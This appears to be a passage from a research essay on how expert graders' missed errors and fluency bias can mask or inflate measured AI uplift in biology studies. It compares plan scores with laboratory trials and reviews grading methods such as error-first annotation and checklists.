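In case 1, the model doubles the number of sound plans, but the measured share of sound plans rises by less than a third. Missing errors benefits only flawed plans, and the control arm has more of those, so the effect doesn't cancel out between the arms as general generosity does. Graders wrongly pass 18 control plans and 16 assisted ones, which hides 2 of the 10 points that the model added.

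Missed errors also make a real effect harder to distinguish from chance. Using the same sample-size formula as for the test of plain and polished plans, a study with perfect graders would need 199 plans in each arm to distinguish true rates of 10% and 20%. If graders missed a fifth of flawed plans, those rates would appear as 28% and 36%, and the study would need 532 plans in each arm.

The model in case 2 doesn't help anyone write a sound plan. But graders pass 36 flawed plans in the assisted group and only 18 in the control group, so a company would report that its model raised the success rate by 64%.

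Case 3 combines the two effects. The measured difference is 24 points, more than double the true 10, but the measured ratio is below 2 because the 18 control plans that passed by mistake make the baseline too high. A company that reports differences would therefore overstate the uplift, while one that reports ratios would understate it, even with the same plans and grades. The measured ratio would exceed 2 only if detection in the assisted arm fell below 55%.

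Case 4 assumes that graders guess from the writing that a model helped and then judge the plan more harshly. They catch nearly every flawed plan but also reject a fifth of the sound ones, so real uplift looks like harm. No published study seems to have found expert graders doing this. In the nearest evidence, from Nahar and colleagues, lay readers gave flawed reasoning lower marks when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "human". Experts may often fail to recognise AI writing anyway.

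Something similar may have happened in medicine. *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments Subject to Outcome Misclassification* (Heng and Shaw, 2022) discusses a large trial that gave men either finasteride or a placebo to see whether the drug prevented prostate cancer. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 18% of the men on the drug and 24% of those on the placebo. But they found high-grade cancers, the more aggressive kind, in 6.4% of the drug group and 5.1% of the placebo group.

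Several follow-up studies suggested that doctors' misclassification of the cancers might explain this puzzle. A treatment can change the size of an organ or the pattern of a tumour, which can make disease easier or harder to find. Heng and Shaw point out that this can bias a trial even when blinding works. A language model could likewise change both how many errors a plan contains and how easy they are to see.

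### Why a small gap in detection matters

When the false-alarm rate is the same in both arms, the measured difference is the sum of two parts:

measured difference = true difference × (d − f) + (d − d′) × (1 − v′)

Here d is the detection rate in the control arm, d′ is the rate in the assisted arm, and v′ is the share of assisted plans that are sound. The first part is the real uplift, reduced by the graders' mistakes. The second is the spurious uplift that arises when graders catch a smaller share of the flawed plans in the assisted arm.

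The second part can easily outweigh the shrinkage, because it is the gap in detection rates multiplied by the share of assisted plans that are flawed, which is usually large. With the numbers in case 3, the two effects cancel when graders catch 80% of flawed plans in the control arm and 77.5% in the assisted arm. Any larger gap inflates the measured uplift. If graders caught only 30% of flawed control plans, about the rate at which the BMJ's reviewers found individual errors, the effects would cancel at a gap of nearly 9 points.

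If nobody in either arm writes a sound plan, the true difference is zero and every plan that passes is a grader's mistake. The measured difference in pass rates is then d − d′, which reflects only how often graders make that mistake in each arm. This case is plausible, since no plan in RAND's trial reached the satisfactory part of the scale and nobody in Anthropic's protocol trial produced a complete protocol.

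Epidemiologists face the same problem when an outcome is rare. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* describes simulated vaccine studies with imperfect infection tests. When the tests gave no false positives, missing the same share of real infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people hardly affected the results. When the tests gave false positives for 1% of uninfected people, the vaccine always looked less effective than it was, and the measure of its effect was off by 8% to 38%.

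The 1% presumably matters so much because most people in such a study are uninfected. By the same logic, because most attack plans are flawed, passing a flawed plan distorts the results more than failing a sound one.

### Counting fatal errors instead

Some trials report the average number of fatal errors per plan, not the share of plans that pass. If plans contain t fatal errors on average, and graders find a share e of them and wrongly flag g things that aren't fatal errors, then:

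recorded errors = e × t + g

We use d for the share of flawed plans that graders reject, because e is the share of errors that they find. A grader who finds one of four errors in a plan has an e of 25% for that plan but has still rejected it.

Suppose control plans contain 8 fatal errors on average, assisted plans contain 5, and graders find 80% of the errors in both groups with no false flags. They record an average of 6.4 errors in control plans and 4.0 in assisted plans. The measured difference is 2.4 instead of the true 3, but the measured ratio of assisted to control errors is still correct at 62.5%.

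False flags distort the ratio of error counts. If graders also wrongly flag one item per plan, the averages become 7.4 and 5.0, and the assisted plans appear to have 68% as many errors. Missed errors shrink the ratio of pass rates, but wrongly failing some sound plans leaves that ratio correct as long as graders catch every flawed one.

Counting errors doesn't correct for unequal detection. If each plan in both arms contains 6 fatal errors, and graders find 80% of them in control plans and 60% in assisted plans, they record an average of 4.8 and 3.6 per plan, so the model seems to have removed a quarter of the errors although it removed none.

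### Could missed errors explain 4.3 against 6.6?

We can also ask how unequal the grading would have to be to produce a reported result on its own. *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics* (2021) describes a method by VanderWeele and Li for calculating this in medical and social studies. Heng and Shaw use a related idea, the "warning accuracy", below which measurement is inaccurate enough that a trial's conclusion might change.

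In Anthropic's protocol trial, graders recorded an average of 4.3 fatal errors in protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 in those written with Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose the two groups really made the same number of errors and the graders raised no false flags. The ratio of the detection rates must then equal the ratio of the counts:

4.3 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 0.65

Graders would have had to find errors in the Mythos Preview protocols only about 65% as often as in the Opus 4.6 ones.

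| Errors found in Opus 4.6 protocols | Errors found in Mythos Preview protocols, if the true counts were equal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 65% |
| 80% | 52% |
| 60% | 39% |

False flags would widen the required gap. If the graders found 80% of the errors in the Opus 4.6 protocols, and wrongly failed 5% of the gates that should have passed in both groups, they would have to have found about 50% of the errors in the Mythos Preview protocols.

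A gap of 28 points or more seems too large for writing style alone to explain, because people in both groups were using a recent Claude model. With only 10 and 12 protocols, chance is a more obvious alternative explanation than fluency.

A smaller gap could still account for part of the result. If graders found 80% of the errors in the comparison group's plans and 70% in the Mythos Preview group's, the true averages would be about 8.3 and 6.1. Mythos Preview would then have reduced fatal errors by 26%, not the 35% calculated from the recorded counts.

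Fluency bias is a greater worry when one group has no model. Anthropic's trial also had an internet-only control group, but the system card shows that group's count only in a chart, so the same calculation would require estimating the count by eye.

### Correcting the measured share

If researchers knew how often their graders made mistakes, they could rearrange the pass-rate formula to recover the true share of sound plans:

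v = (m − (1 − d)) / (d − f)

In case 1, the assisted arm's 36% becomes (0.36 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or the correct 20%. Rogan and Gladen (1978) proposed this kind of correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Researchers now use it for scores that language models give.

The correction depends heavily on d. Here is what it gives for the control arm, where graders passed 28% of plans and the true share of sound plans is 10%:

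| Detection rate that researchers assume | Corrected share of sound plans |
|---|---|
| 70% | −3% |
| 75% | 4% |
| 80% (the true rate) | 10% |
| 85% | 15% |
| 90% | 20% |

Overestimating the detection rate, d, by 10 points doubles the estimated number of sound plans, and underestimating it by 10 points makes that number negative. Anyone using the formula therefore needs a precise estimate of d, which requires graders to read many plans whose flaws the researchers already know.

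Suppose graders catch 16 of 20 plans known to be flawed, then pass 14 of the 50 plans in the control arm. Even if they never reject a sound plan, the corrected estimate of sound plans is 10%, with a 95% interval from zero to about 35% under the standard formula. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 20 test plans, so testing the graders on more plans would help more than doubling the number of participants.

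Lee and colleagues consider a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of right ones and passes 30% overall. They calculate that it must be tested on about 200 answers already known to be right or wrong for the confidence interval to be narrower than 10 percentage points, even if it can mark unlimited other answers.

Published attempts have run into these problems with much simpler material than attack plans. The 2026 paper *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating* tests whether language models recommend products and films that exist in a given catalogue, with another model as the judge. It had only three labelled examples of non-existent films for estimating one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected results fell below zero.

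*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in conversations between customers and AI agents. In one batch, it reported no defects, although people confirmed 23. The correction formula could not recover them because it only rescales the number of defects a judge reports. Researchers would have the same problem if a grading panel passed every attack plan.

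### One correction for both arms

The correction can do more harm than good if researchers use a single detection rate for both arms when the true rates differ. Suppose they test their graders on plain, unaided plans, find that d is 80%, and apply it to everything:

| Case | True share of sound plans in assisted arm | Share passed | Share after using d = 80% for both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 46% | 32.5% |
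| 3 | 20% | 52% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The corrected control share is 10% each time. In case 2, where the model had no effect, the raw pass rates gave an uplift of 1.64 times and the corrected rates gave 3.25 times. The correction subtracts the flawed plans that graders would have passed at the usual rate, which makes the remaining surplus look larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. It compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers, using a third model as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

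Gemma was 12.7 points behind on the judge's raw marks. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, so a researcher who relied on that correction would have been confident and wrong. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave an estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

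The separate correction was very imprecise because d − f was only about 0.09 for Gemma's answers. The formula divides by that number, so small errors become large. If d equals f, graders fail flawed and sound plans equally often, and no correction can recover the true rate from their verdicts.

Another method in Fiedler's comparison did better. It starts from human-checked answers for each model and uses the judge's marks only to refine the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. Uplift researchers would struggle to use it because they cannot carry out a sample of each arm's plans to see which work.

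Researchers can test graders on other texts with known errors, but those errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones in the study's plans. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) makes this point about health trials, where error rates from a separate validation study may not apply to the trial and may differ between its arms. For uplift studies, the test plans would need to resemble the plans in each arm, including in how they are written.

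### The case for masking

The argument that missed errors hide uplift assumes that graders catch errors at the same rate in AI-assisted and unassisted plans. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* states that, in medical trials with a yes-or-no outcome, the measured effect is smaller than the real one if the chance of misclassifying a patient does not depend on their treatment and the mistakes are independent of other errors.

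The first half of the argument is well supported, since experts who review papers and protocols miss many errors and graders of attack plans probably do too. The second half, that graders miss errors equally often in both arms, is weaker. Blinding and a shared rubric make it more plausible but don't ensure it.

If this is true, a finding of no significant uplift is less reassuring than it looks, especially from a small trial. That includes the RAND and OpenAI trials, even though their graders scored on scales, because a missed error can still raise a flawed plan's score and hide some of its disadvantage. People who treat measured uplift as a minimum are assuming, whether or not they say so, that graders catch errors equally often in plans made with and without AI.

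### The case for inflation

The most familiar argument that missed errors inflate measured uplift is that language models write fluently and fluent writing hides errors. It assumes that assisted plans read better, that experts therefore catch fewer errors in them, and that nothing else about the plans offsets this. It is plausible that assisted plans read better, and OpenAI's assisted participants did write longer answers. But the evidence that fluent writing hides errors comes mainly from lay readers, and detailed explanations sometimes help experts find mistakes, which may offset the effect of fluency.

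*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes the risk more broadly. A trial can show that AI raised scores without showing that it made people more capable, because the outcome may measure only the part of the task that AI makes easier.

Graders could also catch errors at different rates in assisted and unaided plans for reasons unrelated to polish. It is plausible, but untested, that unaided plans contain more omissions and assisted plans more wrong numbers. If so, graders may find the errors in unaided plans more easily, especially with a rubric that lists the necessary steps.

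A model can even lower the detection rate by reducing the number of fatal errors in flawed plans. Suppose graders find each fatal error 30% of the time in both arms. By the earlier peer-review calculation, they will reject 76% of plans with four fatal errors but only 51% of plans with two. If flawed control plans have four errors, flawed assisted plans have two, and 10% of plans in each arm are sound, graders will pass 32% of control plans and 54% of assisted plans.

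The model in this example halved the number of fatal errors in the flawed plans, but it didn't enable any more people to write a plan that works, which is what the pass rate is supposed to measure. This kind of inflation can occur without fluency bias, and it should grow as models improve and fewer errors remain.

Imperfect grading therefore always masks some uplift, but it inflates uplift only if graders miss errors more often in AI-assisted plans than in control plans. Nobody has measured that gap in an uplift study. Where sound plans are rare, a gap of a few percentage points would be enough to turn an underestimate of the difference between arms into an overestimate. Ratios are harder to inflate, as case 3 shows, because flawed plans that pass in the control arm raise the baseline.

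### Why the choice of threshold matters

Companies compare uplift with thresholds, and missed errors affect each kind of threshold differently.

According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's expert trials measured uplift of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Claude Opus 4.5, just below a threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Those ratios came from protocol scores, but undeserved points affect them in the same way that undeserved passes affect ratios of pass rates.

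In an invented example, the assisted arm scores 59.1 points and the unassisted arm scores 30, a ratio of 1.97. If graders wrongly awarded 3 of those points in each arm, the correct ratio is 56.1 ÷ 27, or 2.08, which puts the model over the threshold. If they wrongly awarded 3 points only in the assisted arm, the correct ratio is 1.87. When a result is this close to the threshold, it is unclear which side the model belongs on unless somebody has tested the graders.

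*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 527 participants by Amazon and the research company Nemesys Insights. Experts who did not know which plans involved a model scored each plan four to six times, covering its technical and operational aspects. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the difference in scores was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale.

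If we apply a 10-point threshold to the pass rates above, the real 10-point gain in case 1 is measured as 8 points and falls short, while the non-existent gain in case 2 is measured as 18 and qualifies. Gupta and colleagues also required uplift both between people who wrote plans with and without the model and between the same people's plans before and after they revised them with it. Requiring both makes a chance result less likely but protects less against fluency bias, which could raise the scores of both new and revised plans.

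Anthropic's benchmark for its protocol trial was an average of fewer than 1.8 fatal errors in the assisted group, regardless of the control group's average. Missed errors lower the assisted group's average, so they can only make the model look more dangerous by this measure. If graders found 60% of fatal errors, protocols with a true average of 3 would be scored as averaging 1.8.

Missed errors therefore don't undermine Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview did not reach the benchmark, since catching them would have raised the average above 4.3 errors per protocol. The true average could have been below 1.8 only if graders had flagged, on average, more than 2.5 errors per protocol that weren't there.

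## Do plan scores agree with what happens in the laboratory?

Researchers can ask people to do laboratory work and measure what they produce instead of grading their writing, so fluent prose can't affect the result. A few uplift trials have done this, but most were small or short.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest such trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together imitate a riskier procedure. Nobody taught them the techniques, so they had to work out a method and pick the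 right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

The researchers set numerical targets for each task, and staff used instruments to measure whether each participant's sample met them, without knowing which arm it came from. Blinding works better here than it does for written plans, because staff can't tell from a tube of liquid who or what advised the person who made it. The researchers later changed a few targets, one of them after the trial had ended, but they did so before learning who had used a model.

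The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin. The clearest difference was on a task where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without.

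Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how the trial had gone. They estimated that a novice with access to AI is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it.

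The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting that about 19% of people without a model and 40% of people with one would finish the core tasks. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase, from 6.6% to about 9.4%, would take roughly 1,500 people in each arm, according to the formula used earlier for the test of plain and polished plans.

Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the assisted arm completed 21 of them. A rubric that gives a point per step could therefore show uplift that disappears when only complete success counts, even if graders never miss an error.

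In a companion study, specialists and people with strong forecasting records overestimated both the novices and the benefit of AI, predicting that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the assisted arm would finish. The trial's designers expected one task to be hard because people usually learn the necessary skills from a mentor, yet more than half of the control arm succeeded at it. Graders of written plans must also judge where a beginner would get stuck.

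### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure in which harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five could use only the internet. A technician had already checked that the procedure worked with the materials provided. The researchers then used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to test whether each sample contained the protein.

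Three of the five people with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 26% of the time. The researchers said the pilot was too small to produce statistically significant results.

The second attempts are harder to interpret. The researchers report that four people in the assisted group and three in the control group had succeeded after two attempts, but they also say that only one more control participant succeeded the second time, which would bring the control total to two, not three. Experts also gave brief help to people who were stuck, which may have contributed to some of the successes.

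While designing the pilot, the researchers noticed that the model in an earlier version, which could take in video and speak, often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers could see at once that the button was missing, but a grader reading the same instruction in a plan would have to know the machine to catch the error. The problem seemed to go away with o1, although participants found its answers overly detailed and lost time sifting through them.

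### Large gains on written questions

Novices do much better with AI when they only have to answer questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having language models and only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, each did longer computing and design tasks under just one of these conditions.

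The study's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This appears to be an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Odds ratios look larger than ordinary ratios, especially when success is common. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the rise from 55% to 69% on one task is a ratio of about 1.2 but an odds ratio of about 1.8.

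Most of the questions had a fixed answer. In several sets, participants had to pick every correct statement from a list, and the researchers checked their choices against an answer key. Good prose can't raise scores on such questions, so fluency bias is very unlikely to explain the overall gain.

Zhang and colleagues used a rubric for one long design exercise, the only one of the eight sets where AI did not help. Novices averaged 0.58 out of 1 without AI and 0.53 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. If fluent answers had swayed whoever applied the rubric, the AI group might have scored higher. But everyone was given the published paper that the exercise was based on, which probably left the models less to add. The researchers also accidentally left part of the question out of the instructions, so they dropped three of the ten criteria for the final part.

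Zhang and colleagues also used language models that did not know who had used AI to analyse participants' written responses. Responses written with AI were about 38 words longer and more often had a step-by-step structure, but they scored slightly lower for clarity. AI may therefore make a novice's writing look more thorough without making it easier to read. These were short responses to questions, and the results might be different for a long plan that a model has helped to edit.

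Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most questions.

### Has anyone carried out graded plans?

Testing graded plans in a laboratory would show directly how well grades predict success. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, scores protocols written by models on a 10-point feasibility scale, on which a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reports that it carried out selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scores, and that models' protocols have proved feasible there.

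The institute does not report how many protocols it tested, how it chose them or how many worked, so we can't calculate how well the scores predicted success. If it picked mainly high-scoring protocols, its tests would provide little evidence about whether low-scoring ones deserved their scores.

Those numbers would be enough for a rough detection rate. Suppose, as in the previous section, that graders pass 28 of 100 plans. If a laboratory carries out all 28 and only 10 work, the graders passed 18 flawed plans. If the 72 rejected plans were all flawed too, the graders caught 72 of 90, or 80%. Carrying out some of the rejected plans would test that assumption and give the false-alarm rate. Skilled staff would have to do the work, perhaps several times, since a sound plan can fail when carried out badly.

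The UK AI Security Institute also compared non-experts who wrote protocols with and without AI. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9). But the laboratory checks it describes were of protocols that models wrote, so it is unclear whether anyone carried out the non-experts' protocols.

A feasibility score can depend heavily on the grader. In *Long-Form Tasks*, an earlier description of the institute's method, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink used the example of genetically modifying a petunia. An autograder scored the models' instructions against a rubric, and human experts then reviewed a small sample of those it had rated feasible. The experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of the sampled instructions.

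The experts followed the rubric closely, so they and the autograder disagreed mostly about how strictly to apply it. The rubric required the instructions to name one component exactly, but the autograder tended to accept a generic description. Pencharz and colleagues were unsure whether naming the component made success much more likely. Testing both kinds of instructions in a laboratory could settle that, which another grader's opinion could not.

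### Why paper and bench disagree

The table compares four of these results.

| Study | What decided the result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: core laboratory tasks | Instruments | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Los Alamos pilot: first attempt | Mass spectrometry | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues: biology questions and tasks | Mostly answer keys | About 5% | Just over 17% |
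| UK AI Security Institute: non-experts' protocols | Judged feasibility | Not stated | 4.7 times the odds |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why AI helped less in the largest laboratory trial than on the written tests. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the core tasks by 4.16, as it did for the biology questions, about 17 people in the assisted arm should have finished, but only 4 did.

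Missed errors can't explain that gap either, because Hong and colleagues used instruments and Zhang and colleagues relied mostly on answer keys. Results on paper and in the laboratory can differ widely even when nobody grades a plan, so a high plan score followed by a poor laboratory result would not, on its own, show that the graders had missed something.

The models' age doesn't explain the difference, because for most of both studies participants used models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

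Differences between the participants are harder to rule out. Half of the people in the laboratory trial were studying biology-related subjects, while those who answered most of the written questions had backgrounds such as English, film and psychology. People who know less may gain more from AI. Hong and colleagues looked for this on one task and found no sign that the benefit of AI depended on experience with biology or language models, but had too few participants to rule it out.

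The tasks also differed greatly. Someone answering a question needs to be right only once and can often recognise a good answer among the options, while someone working in a laboratory has to get a long series of steps right, and one failure can spoil the rest. We can't tell from these studies how much of the gap comes from the length of the work and how much from doing it by hand.

The most common explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill, which text can't easily teach. When OpenAI announced its work with Los Alamos, it noted that writing out the steps of a measurement is much easier than performing it correctly on real samples. Participants in both arms of the eight-week trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation because a video can show a technique.

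But AI seems to have helped most with a task that people thought depended on such skill. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of its own trial, reports signs that models modestly improved performance by helping with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. On the task with the clearest difference, the AI-assisted group succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts.

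Models helped less where participants needed correct facts. On one task that required analysis and a choice of materials, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the control arm, but requested the right ones at about the same rate. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, describes how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND analysed participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

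Novices would struggle to notice such advice. Among people in Zhang and colleagues' study who said they were completely confident, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it.

Better models may therefore narrow the gap between plan scores and laboratory results. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those of mid-2025. But better advice will help only if people use it, and the evidence on use is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute says that novices who interacted more with a model during its laboratory studies were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between use and success on the one task they examined. Neither result shows how more use would affect success, because participants chose how much to use the models.

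To separate poor plans from poor technique, researchers would need skilled staff to carry out the novices' plans. If a plan still failed, the plan was at fault, and researchers could check whether graders had noticed. Otherwise, the problem was the novices' technique.

### Plan scores and the risk of an attack

Walsh objected in 2024 to treating the scores in the RAND and OpenAI trials as measurements of risk. RAND tested whether people could write a plan and OpenAI tested whether they could find information, but neither tested whether anyone could make something dangerous. He thought both organisations may have overstated their conclusions, RAND by suggesting that models did not increase the risk of an attack and OpenAI by describing at most a mild uplift in creating a threat.

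An attacker needs a plan, but a model that doesn't help with planning could still add risk by helping someone work out why a step has failed and try again. A written plan doesn't test that kind of help. Pencharz and colleagues give the absence of trial and error as a reason to doubt that text-based tasks can stand in for laboratory studies.

The objection applies equally to plan scores that show large uplift. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that a large gain in the questions people can answer may bring little or no gain in what they can make. We can't assume that plan scores overstate laboratory ability to the same degree, since nobody in that trial submitted a plan for grading.

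Walsh also thought that reducing text to numbers discards useful information. Because OpenAI gave no points for steps after a missed one, a participant who was one correction away from a working answer could score about the same as someone who had found almost nothing. He suggested comparing the reasons plans fail.

A failed laboratory sample doesn't show where the work went wrong either. The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing a procedure into separate segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. In their pilot, most of the failures on the first attempt came on the second day, and everyone who reached the third day succeeded.

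## Which grading procedures make experts look for errors?

Few studies can carry out the plans they collect, so most will keep relying on graders. A grader who only has to score a plan out of ten can go by a general impression, which tends to favor fluent plans. Other procedures push graders to look for errors. No published study seems to have compared these procedures on attack plans, so the evidence comes mainly from translation research, medical publishing and software engineering.

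### List the errors before giving a score

In error-first grading, the grader marks each mistake where it occurs, notes what would happen to somebody who followed the instruction, and decides whether the mistake is fatal. Only then does the grader score the plan. For the polished saline recipe in the first section, the list might be:

- 90 g of salt is ten times too much, so the solution would be 9% instead of 0.9%. Fatal.
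- No supplier lists Halovance-9, but the recipe works without it. Not fatal.
- Water in an open beaker can't reach 150 °C. Fatal if the saline has to be sterile.

A grader who has written this list is unlikely to give the recipe eight out of ten, and a colleague can check each entry.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach for evaluating machine translation, using English-to-German translations by 12 computer systems and one human. In the usual scoring method, annotators gave each passage a number from 0 to 100. In the new method, they first highlighted every error as major or minor, with a special tag for omissions, and then gave the number. Experts had already marked the errors in the same translations for an earlier study, and the researchers treated the resulting ranking of the translators as correct.

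Annotators who marked errors before giving scores ranked 94.9% of the pairs of translators in the same order as the experts. Those who only gave scores did clearly worse, and they put the human translation in the second-best group, although the experts' marks put it first. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this was because direct scoring is more sensitive to fluency and style. Problems of fluency and style made up 60% of the errors the experts marked in the human translation. Attack plans present a similar problem, since a grader may mark down a sound plan because it reads badly.

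The comparison is biased towards error marking because the experts' ranking also came from marked errors. Marking errors also does not make people thorough. The experts in the earlier study marked 3.37 errors per passage, while a new group using much the same method marked 0.53.

Error marking also takes longer. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that having trained experts mark and classify every error can cost up to ten times as much per passage as collecting a single score, though their simpler method costs less. The increase should be proportionally smaller for attack plans, because a grader spends hours reading a long plan either way.

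Experts find many more errors when a graded text is reviewed again. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed translations in which they or a colleague had already marked errors. Those reviewing their own marks added 30% to 41% more errors, depending on the languages, and those reviewing a colleague's added 55% to 59% more.

Seeing someone else's marks can also mislead a grader. When the researchers planted false error marks on text that nobody had faulted, the typical translator left only 9% to 14% of them unchanged, but one left 79%. Two graders of an attack plan should therefore each list the errors they find before seeing the other's list. They can then swap lists and discuss the differences, so that a fatal error only one of them noticed can still change the verdict.

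### Ask specific questions

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of COBPeer, an online checklist for reviewers of medical papers. After a short training module, 119 beginners who had never reviewed a randomised trial each used it to assess one paper. The checklist covered eight items that reports of trials often leave incomplete, such as how the researchers assigned people to groups, and bullet points listed exactly what the paper should contain for each item. A ninth item covered whether the paper's main outcome matched the one in the trial's public registration. The instructions allowed at most 30 minutes.

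The researchers compared the beginners' answers with comments from the journals' reviewers, an average of 2.5 per paper. Two experienced reviewers decided which items had a problem.

| | Problems found (out of 421) | False alarms (out of 650 items without a problem) |
|---|---|---|
| Journals' own reviewers | 80 (19%) | 131 (20%) |
| Beginners with COBPeer | 352 (84%) | 241 (37%) |

The journals' reviewers raised concerns about 19% of the items with a problem and 20% of those without one, so their comments did not show which items had problems. The beginners found more than four times as many problems but raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

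If graders make errors at the same rates in both arms, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (d − f), the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If graders of attack plans had the beginners' rates, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 4.7 points. With the journal reviewers' rates, it would be measured as zero.

Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The beginners had only this task and knew they were in a study, while the journals' reviewers had many other tasks and nobody had specifically asked them to check these items. The researchers also did not randomly assign papers to one method or the other. The study is therefore better evidence that people overlook what nobody asks them to check than that beginners can replace experts.

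Some questions worked much better than others. Beginners who checked whether each paper gave the trial's registration details found 16 of the 18 problems and wrongly flagged only 5 of the other 101 papers. When they checked the reporting of side effects, they flagged 113 of the 119 papers, including 44 of the 48 that had no problem. Side effects were harder to judge because nearly any account of them could be fuller, while a registration number is either given or not.

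Randomised trials of checklists have been less encouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reviewed two, both at the journal *Medicina Clínica*, and found that checklists did not improve the final papers. But the reviewers who used them were statisticians, who may already have known what to look for. The trials also scored the revised papers, so a checklist could have helped reviewers find errors that the authors did not fix.

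Software engineers have compared checklists with free reading more directly. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, had teams of graduate students look for known faults in written specifications. Students with a general checklist found no more faults than those who read however they liked. Students who followed detailed instructions for finding particular kinds of fault found more than either group. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success.

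Anthropic's critical-failure gates resemble those detailed instructions. A gate should work best when the grader has to write down an answer. A grader can tick "Is the concentration correct?" without thinking, but has to divide 90 g by one litre to answer "What is the final concentration?" *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the scoring criteria before collecting data, trying them on sample outputs and applying the same ones in both arms. Gates written after reading mostly assisted plans will mostly cover the errors in those plans.

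Gates add only a few minutes per plan, but experts need time to write them. Gates also cover only the errors that their writers thought of, so the form should end with a question about whether the plan would fail for any other reason.

### Look up every product, quantity and citation

Graders often accept details they could have looked up. The peer reviewers who missed invented citations probably never searched for them. When fact-checking is a separate step, one person lists every product, quantity and citation in the plan, looks each one up, and marks it as confirmed, contradicted or not found. A grader then uses the results to judge whether the plan would work.

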